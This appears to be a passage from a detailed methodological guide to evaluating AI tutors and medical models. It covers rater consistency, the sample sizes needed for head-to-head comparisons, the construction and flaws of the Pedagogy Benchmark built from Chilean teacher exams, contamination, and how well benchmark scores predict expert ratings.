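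No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement reflects firm differences of opinion and how much reflects individual physicians' inconsistency. Inconsistency could account for much of it. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians regraded 20 of their own decisions on data from patients monitored at home. They matched their earlier grades 75.8% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 55% to 95%, and matched one another 59.7% of the time. A tester can measure this inconsistency with little extra work by having each rater judge a few cases twice.

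The 2.4% figure also doesn't rule out clashes like the one among the mental health experts, because a physician who is strict about boundaries and lenient about tone would look average overall.

### When different raters pick different winners

In Google's learning arena, educators played pupils and then chose the conversation in which they were better able to achieve their learning goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o tied for first on this question. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* reports that reviewers who read the same conversations clearly preferred Gemini when asked which tutor better helped the student achieve that goal.

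The role-players knew how it felt to receive the help. The reviewers had just completed 25 ratings based on principles of good teaching, including one about giving away answers too quickly. This may have influenced what they looked for. Hiring more people for either group would make that group's verdict more precise but would not bring the two verdicts closer together.

Neither the reviewers' verdict nor that of the teachers who played pupils shows whether pupils learn more. A school that wants a tutor for supervised lessons should still give more weight to the reviewers, since a pupil who gets the answer quickly may feel helped but learn little. A company that wants to know whether pupils will keep using its tutor at home has more reason to listen to the teachers who played pupils, though real pupils would be better still.

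Changing the raters does not always change the result. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians ranked and scored analyses of nine medical cases. Six analyses of each case were by models and three by other physicians. Raters judging a case from their own specialty tended to give slightly lower scores than the others, but no difference was statistically significant. The case made more difference, with agreement on the rankings ranging from 0.39 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was weak for a rare disease affecting several organs, as one might expect, but equally weak for a common heart condition.

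### How many match-ups a comparison needs

Reliable ratings are no help if there are too few conversations. The number of match-ups needed depends on how far the true win rate is from 50%. If *d* is that distance, the usual approximation is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*² ≈ 1.96 / *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when two models are equally good. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss.

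A tester needs about 780 independent match-ups to tell a 55% win rate from 50%, and about 195 to tell 60% from 50%. Halving the difference quadruples the number needed. The arena had about 333 match-ups per pairing, enough to detect a win rate of about 58%, and Gemini's lowest win rate was 61.0%. At the times assumed earlier, 780 match-ups, each reviewed as many times as in the arena, would take about 1,800 paid hours per pair of models.

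These numbers exclude ties, which can be common. On accuracy, physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues preferred Gemini to Claude in 28.5% of comparisons, preferred Claude in 26.4%, and rated the two about equal in the other 45%. At that rate, getting 780 decisive results would take more than 1,400 comparisons. But Gemini won only 52% of the decisive results, and confirming a lead that small would take more than 5,000 decisive results. A hospital choosing between the two would do better to decide on price or privacy.

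### Why repeated ratings count for less

A tester could collect 780 ratings by asking 78 reviewers to read the same ten pairs of conversations. The tester would learn a lot about those ten pairs but little about the two tutors. If the role-player happened to be more cooperative with one tutor, all 78 reviewers would be reading conversations that favored that tutor.

The effective number of ratings, for *n* match-ups with *k* reviews each, is:

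effective number = *n* × *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings of the same match-up. If *ρ* is 0, every rating counts in full, and if it is 1, extra ratings add nothing. At an assumed 0.4, the arena's roughly 1,080 assessments per pairing are worth about 570 independent ones.

This also shows how to divide a budget between conversations and reviews. If a conversation takes 40 minutes and each review takes 30, a match-up with one review takes 70 minutes and gives one effective rating. With two reviews, it takes 100 minutes and gives 1.43 effective ratings, still 70 minutes per effective rating. With three, it takes 130 minutes and gives 1.67, or 78 minutes each. Someone who only wants to rank two models should therefore get one or two reviews per conversation and spend the rest of the budget on new conversations. A third or fourth reviewer is worth paying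 for when each conversation needs a reliable score of its own.

Ratings can also be linked because they share a question or a grader. Feng and colleagues resampled whole questions, each with all its ratings, to see how far the results moved, then did the same with whole graders. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was robust, with a 95% interval of 18.4 to 30.8 points by question and 18.4 to 30.7 by grader. Claude's result was not robust, moving from 1.5 points below zero, which could easily be chance, to 7.5 points below, which was just statistically significant.

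### Comparing one round with the next

When a tester repeats an evaluation a year later to see whether models have improved, the raters and the procedure may also have changed.

A new panel may be harsher or kinder than the old one. In the study of escalating delusions, one of the four raters averaged 2.47 on the main scale, while the others averaged 2.09 to 2.21. If that rater had joined only in the second year, the gap could have been mistaken for a change in the models. To correct for this, the tester can include anchor items, which are conversations from the first round that the new panel rates again without knowing which they are. If the old panel gave them an average of 5.2 and the new one gives 4.8, the tester can add 0.4 to the new scores. Match-ups are less affected because a harsh rater is harsh to both models, but a new panel may still have different preferences.

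Changing the reviewers' instructions can do as much damage, even when the new ones are better. Adding one criterion about giving away answers, for example, could alter how reviewers judge everything else. Before switching, the tester should have the whole panel rate the same conversations, with a randomly chosen part using the old instructions and the rest using the new ones. The difference between the two groups' ratings shows how much of any later change comes from the wording.

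A tested model may also be unavailable later. OpenAI offered no dated copy of the ChatGPT-4o used in the arena, and Feng and colleagues could find no version number for OpenEvidence. A fixed reference model solves this if the tester can keep it running, which usually means downloading an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its files). The tester then compares every new model with the reference and uses the Bradley–Terry method to link the rounds. As models improve, the reference will eventually lose nearly every comparison and no longer help to distinguish them. The tester should add a stronger reference before that happens and run both for at least one round.

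Raters' standards may rise because they use better models themselves. Anchor items also reveal this, since raters will score the old conversations lower than before, although they may recognise a dated style and mark it down for that. Whether to correct for higher standards depends on the purpose. A tester measuring progress since last year should adjust the new scores to the old scale. A school deciding whether an AI tutor is good enough to buy now should probably use the new scores unadjusted.

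## Building a multiple-choice test from professional exams

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the expert work is writing the questions and the answer key. Lelièvre and colleagues built the Pedagogy Benchmark, a test of teaching knowledge, from the exams of Chile's education ministry, which had already paid for most of that work.

### From 9,978 questions to 1,143

The exams help decide whether teachers in Chile's publicly funded schools advance in their careers. Teachers who fail twice can lose their seniority or their jobs, so the ministry has good reason to write the questions carefully. Lelièvre and colleagues collected 192 exam papers from 2017 to 2023, for levels from nursery to adult education, and extracted 9,978 multiple-choice questions.

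They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to read the scanned papers and translate the questions into English. Someone fluent in both languages checked a small random sample from each paper, and the team copied the answers by hand from separate keys. Because the ministry reuses questions, a program then removed those with nearly identical wording. In many years, more than 30% of the questions also appeared in another year.

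One expert in teaching read the remaining questions and removed those that tested only subject knowledge, were unclear or badly translated, or depended on Chilean law or culture. The expert also made small edits to others. Finally, the researchers tried the questions on 36 models and removed the roughly 10% that most models got wrong. That left 1,143 questions, about one in nine of the original pool. Of these, 920 cover general teaching and 223 form a separate test on special educational needs.

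In one question, a nursery teacher wants to know whether children can communicate the properties of natural objects, such as colour or texture. One child draws stones of different sizes, another comments on his reflection in a spoon, a third collects leaves in a basket, and a fourth rubs some seeds and says "prickly". The answer is the fourth child, the only one who puts a property of a natural object into words. Teachers regularly do this kind of matching in their work, but without four options to choose from.

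### What one run costs

Every model gets a prompt with three sample questions and answers from the same subject, followed by the real question and an instruction to reply with only a letter. The samples are fixed and don't count towards the score. There are three for each of seven subjects, which leaves 899 of the 920 general questions. A program reads the letter and accepts variants such as "Answer: A". The researchers excluded any model that gave unreadable answers more than 5% of the time.

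The published example prompt has about 570 words, or roughly 750 tokens. If that is typical, a full run takes about 670,000 input tokens and only a few thousand output tokens.

Reasoning models cost more because they work through a problem in writing before they answer, and providers charge for that text as output. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, built a larger benchmark of 10,012 questions from teacher exams in the US, China and India. With reasoning switched on, a Qwen model wrote about 3,800 extra characters per question on the American mathematics exams and 5,800 on the general teaching exams, or roughly 1,000 to 1,500 tokens. The table assumes 1,200 extra tokens per question and uses October 2026 prices from Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), a leaderboard for models that mark handwritten mathematics.

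| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One run, letter only | One run with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 / $3 | $0.35 | $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 / $25 | $3.50 | $30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $7 | $61 |

*Estimates for 899 questions, assuming 750 input tokens each. Actual reasoning lengths vary widely between models.*

Even the most expensive of these runs costs very little compared with adding a model to Google's tutoring arena, which would take about 760 paid hours.

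Turning on reasoning can also change a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 76.8% to 85.4% on the Pedagogy Benchmark, but the newer Claude Opus 4 gained only about one point. Li and colleagues found that the effect depends on the subject. Their Qwen model gained 26.1 points on the American mathematics questions but only 0.9 on American questions about general teaching principles, and it lost 2.1 on the Chinese equivalent. A school that plans to turn reasoning off to save money or time should therefore look at the model's score without it.

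### Reading the scores

The 97 models scored between 28% (Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta) and 89% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). *Application-Driven Pedagogical Knowledge Optimization of Open-Source LLMs* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 21 January 2026 the public leaderboard had grown to about 150 models, with scores from 21% to 91%. Gemini 3 Pro was first with 90.55%, answering 16 more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro had.

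Gemini 2.5 Pro beat second-placed o3 by only eight questions out of 899, and the choice of questions alone gives each score a margin of about two points either way. Lelièvre and colleagues found little variation between repeat runs, but those runs all used their own set-up. Singh and colleagues ran three of the same models and got scores 1.0, 1.0 and 3.2 points higher than the leaderboard's. They chose the sample questions at random, and their percentages suggest that they scored all 920 questions instead of 899. Scores from different teams are therefore harder to compare than the small variation between repeat runs suggests.

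The researchers estimate that teachers would score about 50%, but the evidence for this figure is weak. They had no results for individual questions, so they gave each question the average mark that teachers got on the exam paper it came from, using results from more than 25,000 teachers. Those papers also contained questions on subject knowledge, which the reviewer had removed from the benchmark. The averages also include any faulty questions that the researchers later deleted, which may have lowered teachers' marks. No teacher sits exams in every subject, as the models in effect did. The estimate is therefore too weak to show whether a model that scores 60% knows more about teaching than the average Chilean teacher.

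### The questions that most models missed

The last cleaning step used models' answers to decide which questions were good enough to test models. Lelièvre and colleagues inspected the questions that 31 of the 36 models had missed and found grammatical errors, ambiguous wording and questions with more than one correct answer. Removing such questions makes the test fairer. For example, if the answer key lists the wrong letter, every model that answers correctly loses a mark.

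But models can also share a mistake. Suppose a question asks how to help a struggling reader, and nearly every model chooses to match the lesson to the child's "learning style", a popular idea with little research behind it. If the examiners' key rejects that option, the filter could delete the question, even though a school would want to know that the models got it wrong.

If 36 models each guessed independently among four options, there would be only about an 8% chance that 31 or more would be wrong. So most of the removed questions were probably not just hard. A faulty answer key or a mistake shared by the models could have led them to choose options marked wrong more often than guessing would.

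Removing the questions also raised the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% on the remaining questions, but it would have scored about 80% on the full set if it had missed all the removed ones. If the few models that answered the removed questions correctly were the strongest, the filter also removed questions that could have separated them from the rest.

A more careful approach is to sort the missed questions before deleting any. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested models on medical exams. Among the questions that all twelve of their main models missed, they flagged those where at least eight models chose the same wrong option, then inspected them for patterns. A tester could also ask two experts to answer the flagged questions without seeing the answer key. If both choose the keyed answer, the question should stay.

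Li and colleagues built a harder test from questions that at least one leading model had answered wrongly, and experts supplied a verdict and an explanation for each. On the resulting 1,050 questions, the spread among leading models widened from 12.6 to 37.1 points and their order changed. The wider spread is useful, but the new order is not a fair ranking. The set includes every question that the overall leader missed and only a sample of the other models' mistakes, so the leader was bound to do badly. It would be fairer to select the questions with one group of models and use them to compare a different group.

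### One country and one reviewer

Chilean examiners may value different teaching methods than schools in Kenya or Scotland do. Lelièvre and colleagues looked for similar exams elsewhere, but many countries have none, and others had not released theirs under an open licence.

The choice of country probably matters little for separating strong models from weak ones. Li and colleagues ranked 36 model configurations on the American, Chinese and Indian exams separately, and the rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 between any two countries. The correlations are this high partly because the range of models is very wide, and closely matched models can still rank differently from one country to another. Qwen3.6 27B came second on the American exams but eighth on the Indian ones, which consist mainly of papers for particular subjects and teaching posts.

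Relying on one reviewer is a greater weakness and would take less work to fix. That person alone decided what counted as knowledge of teaching, so nobody can calculate how often another expert would have agreed. A second expert could review a random sample of a few hundred questions, including rejected ones, in a few days.

Some questions that survived the review are still debatable. In one, a restless preschool boy leaves his seat, hides his classmates' materials and rarely finishes tasks, and the test-taker must choose which area his support should focus on. The official answer is "cognitive", presumably because the boy struggles to pay attention, but a teacher could reasonably argue for "social" or "emotional". A model that picks one of those loses a mark because its answer differs from the examiners', even though it may not lack the relevant knowledge.

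### Guessing and giveaway options

A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the share it knows is:

share known = (score − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)

This is the same correction for chance that kappa makes. It lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 89% to 85%, the estimated score for teachers from 50% to 33%, and Llama 3.2 1B's score from 28% to 4%. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model on the list, therefore showed almost no knowledge of teaching. The formula is only approximate because a model with partial knowledge can rule out one or two options and guess among the rest.

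Models can also favor answer options in certain positions. Lelièvre and colleagues tested this by moving the correct answer to each of the four positions, and found that some models tended to avoid option D. This had little effect on overall scores, since the benchmark's correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the four letters, but it could affect scores a lot on a test with an uneven answer key. Ye and colleagues suggest reporting the range of scores across different prompt formats, which most testers can afford at a few dollars a run.

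A subtler problem is that the options can give the answer away. Exam writers often make the right answer longer or more carefully qualified than the wrong ones, and a model can learn to spot this. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes two checks. The first is a baseline that ignores the question and always picks the option most often correct in the training data. The second pairs each question with the options from a different question. This should reduce a model that relies on the question to chance, so a model that still scores well must be using clues in the options. Lelièvre and colleagues report no such check, so we don't know how much of a Pedagogy Benchmark score a model could earn from the options alone.

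### Taking away the options

Researchers have also altered exam questions to test how much high scores depend on the format. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this matters in medicine because a model that reasons through a case may cope with an unfamiliar patient, while one that matches patterns from its training data may fail.

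Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 14 models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks in the usual multiple-choice format. They then removed the options from the 2,576 questions whose answers were words or sentences, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge whether each free-text answer matched the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Accuracy fell most for MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only models in the study that their developer had specialised for medicine.

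Blind guessing explains about 12 points of the 31-point drop from 82%. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed on the rest would score about 63% with four options. Much of the remaining drop could come from models that recognise correct answers they couldn't have produced, or that rule out wrong ones. But some of it may come from the test itself. The judge may have rejected correct answers that differed from the key, and some questions make little sense without their options. The nursery question is an extreme case, because nobody could name the child who said "prickly" without seeing the list.

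Another alteration, used in *None of the Others* (2025), replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model can no longer score by recognising a familiar phrase and has to reject the three remaining options. The researchers made this change to 950 Spanish university-entrance questions and 13,346 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general and professional knowledge. A program first screened out questions that already had options such as "all of the above", since the substitution would have made them confusing.

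*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that fine-tuning (further training) models for this format raised their accuracy on such questions to only 57.7%, still well below their accuracy on the standard versions.

A model may score low on altered questions for reasons other than memorisation. Choosing "None of the above" requires a different skill, the confidence to reject every specific answer, which a model could lack even if it knows the subject. The change also doesn't suit every question. Many items in the Pedagogy Benchmark ask for the *most appropriate* activity, and when the best option is removed, the second best becomes the most appropriate one left. A model that chose it would be answering sensibly but would be marked wrong.

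### Leaked questions and training for the test

If a model has seen the questions and answers during training, its score partly measures memory. Lelièvre and colleagues think their first results were free of this problem because nobody had published the English questions before. The Spanish exam papers were online, but without the answers directly attached. The questions are now public, although the *Dataset Card for The Pedagogy Benchmark* requires users to log in and share their contact details. This may prevent automated collection, but it won't stop a developer who wants a high score from training on the questions.

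Singh and colleagues show how much training aimed at a benchmark can raise a score. They ran Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, 30 times on every question in "the pedagogy dataset". They dropped the questions it always got right, trained it on the remaining 440 and then trained it further on its own answers. Its score on the Pedagogy Benchmark rose from 83.4% to 96.5%, six points above Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on the leaderboard. But they don't describe holding back any questions for the final test. If the dataset was the benchmark itself, as their wording suggests, the model was trained on questions that later counted towards its score, and the 96.5% is poor evidence that it knows more about teaching than Gemini 3 Pro. Chile holds the exams every year, so a tester could build a fresh set from later papers and check whether Qwen3-32B still scores higher.

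Leaks are harder to detect in models whose training data is secret. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, which suggests that many of those questions were in their training data, though distinctive options can sometimes be enough to infer the question. But accuracy held up on the questions the models could not reconstruct. This is fairly reassuring, because accuracy should have fallen there if memorization explained most of the high scores.

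### When every good model passes

Licensing exams are meant to keep out people who know too little, so they are poor at ranking those who know a lot. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four leading models from 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. The models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, and no two differed by a statistically significant amount. Teachers' exams are also becoming worse at separating the top models. On the American exams that Li and colleagues used, the best model scored 97.7% and the next four were within four points.

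When the best models all score near the maximum, such a test is nearly useless for choosing among them. A near-perfect score on a medical exam also doesn't mean that a model can handle a doctor's decisions. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), models that did well on exams were much less accurate on clinical decisions drawn from hospital data.

### Ruling models out and choosing cheap ones

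Multiple-choice tests are still useful for screening small models. Gemma 3n E4B, which Google designed for phones and laptops, scored 64% on the Pedagogy Benchmark, while Llama 3.2 1B, which is also small enough for a phone, scored 28%. A charity building an offline assistant for teachers can safely reject Llama on this evidence, without a panel of experts, and spend its money on having teachers try Gemma.

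Price predicts these differences poorly. At any given price, the best and worst models on the Pedagogy Benchmark were about 20 points apart, far more than the margin of error, which was about three points in the middle of the scale. Qwen 3 8B, which runs on a high-end consumer graphics card, scored 74% at 3.5 US cents per million input tokens. Claude 3 Opus, the best model available in April 2024, scored 77% and cost more than 400 times as much. Among the newer models that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5 9B averaged 87.1% across their questions at 15 cents per million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 averaged 85.0% at $14.

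Buyers of small models should also check the scores for their own subject. Scores for the 15 weakest models on the Pedagogy Benchmark varied much more from subject to subject than those for the 15 strongest, so a good average could hide poor results in a subject such as early reading. But the benchmark's 899 questions are divided among seven subjects, an average of about 130 each. At a score of 70%, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so a subject score can reveal a serious weakness but can't show which of two similar models is better.

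## How well automated scores predict expert judgement

A school that chooses an AI tutor by exam score assumes that experts would also prefer the highest-scoring models after watching them teach. Researchers can check this by comparing exam scores with expert judgements of the same models, and Google's expert evaluations cover several of the models that were tested on the teachers' exam.

### Comparing order, gaps and decisions

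A tester starts with models like those a buyer would choose from, and uses the same versions and settings for the automated benchmark and the expert ratings. The simplest way to compare the results is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The estimate is imprecise with few models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.95. With 30, the range is about 0.62 to 0.90.

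A correlation is easier to interpret as the share of pairs that the automated test puts in the right order. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, then for a correlation *r*:

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

When automated scores correlate at 0.8 with expert ratings, they put 80% of pairs in the same order as the experts. At a correlation of 0.25, the figure is 58%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

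Buyers seldom choose between two random models, though. They usually have a shortlist of similar ones. If two models' automated scores are *d* standard deviations apart, the chance that experts would also prefer the higher scorer is:

chance = Φ(*r* × *d* / √(2 × (1 − *r*²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance is 83% for models one standard deviation apart but only 59% for models a quarter of one apart. On a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of ten points, that smaller gap is 2.5 points. The same test can therefore be good at producing a shortlist and poor at choosing from it.

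The last comparison is between the model the tester would choose, which has the best automated score, and the model experts rated highest. The tester checks how much lower experts rated the first model than the second. A school is no worse off if the automated scores put two models in the wrong order but experts think they are equally good.

### LearnLM and the exam

*LearnLM* describes how Google trained Gemini 1.5 Pro further to make it a better tutor. The new training data included sample conversations that each began with teaching instructions, such as not revealing the answer, and raters' judgements of how well the model had followed such instructions. The 2024 evaluation worked much like the later arena, with educators playing pupils and other experts judging the conversations, but every match-up compared LearnLM with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the original Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experts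 rated which tutor had taught better on a seven-point scale, from "first tutor was much better" through "about the same" to "second tutor was much better".

Google reported the average answer as a preference strength, which was +31% for LearnLM over GPT-4o, +13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and +11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are not the percentage of experts who preferred LearnLM. If the end of the scale counts as 100%, each step is worth 33 points, so Google would get about +31% if nearly every expert called LearnLM "slightly better". It would get the same average if about two-thirds called LearnLM "much better" and the other third called GPT-4o "much better".

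| Model | Teachers' exam | Experts' preference for LearnLM over this model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | +31% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 77.3% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | +13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 73.1% | +11% |

*Exam scores from Lelièvre and colleagues, preferences from *LearnLM*.*

The rank correlation between exam scores and expert ratings is −0.4. A school choosing a tutor by exam score would have picked GPT-4o, which answered nine more questions correctly than LearnLM but which the experts liked least.

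The exam reflected some of what Google's training had changed, as LearnLM answered 31 more questions correctly than the Gemini model it came from. But GPT-4o scored higher still without that training, probably because the exam measures knowledge of teaching and Google had mainly trained behaviour. The experts gave LearnLM its largest leads on getting pupils to take an active part, making them aware of their own thinking and arousing their curiosity. Google also analysed a sample of the role-players' reasons for their choices. Some mentioned how readily the tutors gave away answers, which the exam doesn't test. This came up in 34% of cases where the role-players preferred LearnLM and 19% of cases where they preferred another model.

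LearnLM's lead in the experts' ranking may come partly from the design of the test, because Google gave every model the kind of teaching instructions it had trained LearnLM to follow. The educators who played the pupils had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude or Gemini. They did prefer LearnLM to GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's last place is the most secure part of the ranking. In a smaller study with medical students as the learners, nine physicians who teach also preferred LearnLM's teaching to Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but by only 6.1%.

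The rank correlation also depends on which model versions are compared. Lelièvre and colleagues tested two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The October version scored 76.8%, nearly four points more than the June version, which Google's experts had rated. Using the October score by mistake would change the rank correlation from −0.4 to −0.2. The exam table gives no dates for GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, so those versions may not match the ones the experts rated.

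### The 2025 arena

The exam predicted expert judgement better for the models in Google's 2025 arena. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* also reports automated tests of the same five models. In one test, the models marked 2,000 answers by pupils in Ghana, and Google compared the models' marks with experts' marks. In another, the models had to spot pupils' mistakes in mathematics conversations from Khan Academy, an education charity.

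| Model | Teachers' exam | Marking answers | Spotting mistakes | Win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 84.1% | 87.4% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | – | 84.1% | 79.6% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 85.4% | 80.8% | 85.8% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | 76.3% | 78.4% | 18.2% |
| *Rank correlation with experts* | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 | |

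*Win rates are experts' judgements of which tutor taught better, excluding ties. The correlations treat Claude and o3 as tied, as Google's ranking does.*

The correlation of 0.95 is based on only the four of these models that took the exam. Four models can be ranked in just 24 ways, so a test with no validity would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the experts' order. Neither Google nor Lelièvre and colleagues made this comparison. Claude may also have done different amounts of thinking on the two tests, and newer models have replaced all five.

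The exam scores were also a poor guide to how strongly experts preferred one model to another. o3 scored less than one point below Gemini and almost ten points above GPT-4o, but experts preferred Gemini to o3 at odds of 2.9 to 1, and to GPT-4o at 4.5 to 1. By the Bradley–Terry method, these odds imply that o3 would beat GPT-4o only about 61% of the time, so as a tutor it was closer to GPT-4o than to Gemini. A school that bought the top scorer would have made the experts' choice, but if it had treated o3 as practically equal and bought it for some other reason, it would have got a tutor that lost to Gemini in about three in four comparisons.

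ChatGPT-4o ranked fourth on the mistake-spotting test, but the experts ranked it second. A test can therefore measure a skill that tutors need and still be a poor guide to how well a model tutors overall.

### General ability lifts every score

All three automated tests put Gemini first and GPT-4o last. GPT-4o was the oldest of the five models and did worse at nearly everything, so many tests unrelated to teaching would probably have put it last too. The Pedagogy Benchmark shows how strong this effect can be, with a correlation of 0.94 across the models between scores on its general exam and its special-needs exam.

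To find out whether a teaching exam adds anything, a tester can also run a general benchmark and calculate the partial correlation, which removes what both scores share with general ability:

partial correlation = (*r*(TE) − *r*(TG) × *r*(EG)) / √((1 − *r*(TG)²) × (1 − *r*(EG)²))

Suppose a teaching exam and a general benchmark each correlate at 0.80 with expert ratings, and at 0.94 with each other. The partial correlation between the exam and expert ratings, controlling for the general benchmark, is then about 0.23. The exam would predict expert ratings well, but the general benchmark would give nearly the same predictions.

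This may not matter to someone who only wants a ranking, but it becomes a problem when a developer trains a model for one particular skill, as Google did with LearnLM, because that skill can then improve without general ability improving much. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) shows the same thing for language. It compared benchmark scores with people's preferences between models in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with those preferences, and the correlation was particularly strong for tests written in Basque instead of translated from English. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average, and some Spanish and English benchmarks had large negative correlations because better Basque had come at the expense of other languages.

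An exam can predict people's ratings well when it tests the skill they are judging. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores on a set of exams correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings of the models' answers, and scores on defining words correlated at 0.80. The study measured preferences between answers, not experts' views of professional work, so a school or hospital can't count on correlations this high.

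Some teaching skills seem to have little to do with a model's size. On the eight questions in *CSTutorBench* that tested whether a model would give a hint instead of the solution, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 75%, while a GPT model with 20 billion scored 6%. The GPT model did well at telling pupils what to try next, but here it did the next step for them. Testing whether a tutor will withhold the solution requires questions where it could give the solution away.

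### A narrow range of models

Correlations are usually lower when the models are similar. If *u* is the standard deviation of automated scores in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group, then:

*r*(narrow) = *u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

If benchmark scores and expert ratings have a correlation of 0.9 among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the correlation will be about 0.46 among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, assuming the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter all along it. The benchmark is no worse at measuring any single model, but it is much less useful for choosing among the models in the second group.

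The correlation between the two teaching exams also drops among models with similar scores. Lelièvre and colleagues report both scores for 23 models that got between 75% and 80% on the general exam. Among those models, the correlation is 0.54, compared with 0.94 overall. Chance explains some of the drop, since the special-needs exam has only 220 scored questions. But the correlation is still 0.91 among the ten best models on the general exam, even though they were within four points of one another.

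A single weak model can make an automated score seem to predict expert judgement better than it does. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts used a rubric to mark six models' answers to questions about executive decisions. For 32 questions, the researchers also calculated two common measures of how closely an answer's wording matches one written by an expert. One of these, BLEU, has a correlation of 0.68 with the experts' average marks for the six models, but this falls to 0.25 without Mistral Large, which came last on both BLEU and the experts' marks. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all had a BLEU score of 3.5, although the experts' marks for them ranged from 3.30 to 3.78. These figures support the researchers' conclusion that such measures are not useful for judging leading models on this kind of work.

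Mixing different kinds of answer can cause a similar error. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for applying German law to the facts of a case, compares automatic measures with reviewers' average grades for 45 solutions, 30 written by people and 15 by language models. The reviewers did not know who had written each solution. The researchers separated the two groups, which is good practice. If one group's solutions were both longer and better, length would seem to predict quality in the combined set, even if it did not predict which of two models had given the better legal answer. But 15 model solutions are too few for a precise estimate, since an observed correlation of 0.6 among them would fit a true value anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.85.

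A tester should calculate the correlation only among models that a buyer might really choose, because adding weak ones to widen the range can make the result misleading. Some benchmarks no longer separate current models enough for this to work. *InclusionMed* (2026) started with 388 candidate medical benchmarks, shortlisted eight and ran the same eight models on each. The researchers dropped three tests of medical knowledge because scores were too close to the maximum, and HealthBench because its scores differed too little between models.

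On the five harder benchmarks that make up the final index, 22 models averaged between 17.5 and 49.1 out of 100, but their ranking varied by task. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth on medical reasoning and twentieth on carrying out tasks such as working with health records. A hospital choosing a model for paperwork would therefore learn little from GPT-6 Luna's score on diagnosis, even if that score was reliable.

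### Unreliable ratings hide a real link

If experts' ratings contain a lot of chance variation, even an excellent automated test will not correlate strongly with them. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of automated score × reliability of expert score)

Suppose the true correlation between automated and expert scores is 0.8, and the automated score has a reliability of 0.95 and the expert score 0.67. The tester will then observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.95 × 0.67), or about 0.64.

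The tester should correct the correlation of 0.64 only for the experts' unreliability, which gives 0.64/√0.67 = 0.78. The buyer wants to know what experts in general would think, rather than what one small panel said, so it makes sense to remove the panel's unreliability. But the buyer will have to use the automated test with all its flaws, so the test's unreliability is a real limitation. Correcting for both would give 0.8 and leave out that limitation.

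The reliability used in the formula must be that of the scores that were correlated. When a tester compares models, these scores are usually averages over many conversations, which are much more reliable than single ratings. The tester can estimate their reliability by splitting the conversations at random into two halves, scoring every model on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at 0.6, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.2 / 1.6, or 0.75, for the full set.

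The problem is much worse for single answers. If the reliability is about 0.15, as it was for one physician's rating of harm in the AI-written health summaries, even a perfect automated measure could correlate with the ratings at only √0.15, or 0.39. In *EuroExec*, the two wording measures correlated at 0.27 and 0.37 with the experts' marks for individual answers. These correlations look very low, but nobody can tell how poor the measures are without knowing how reliable the marks were.

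### Which questions predict how human tutors teach

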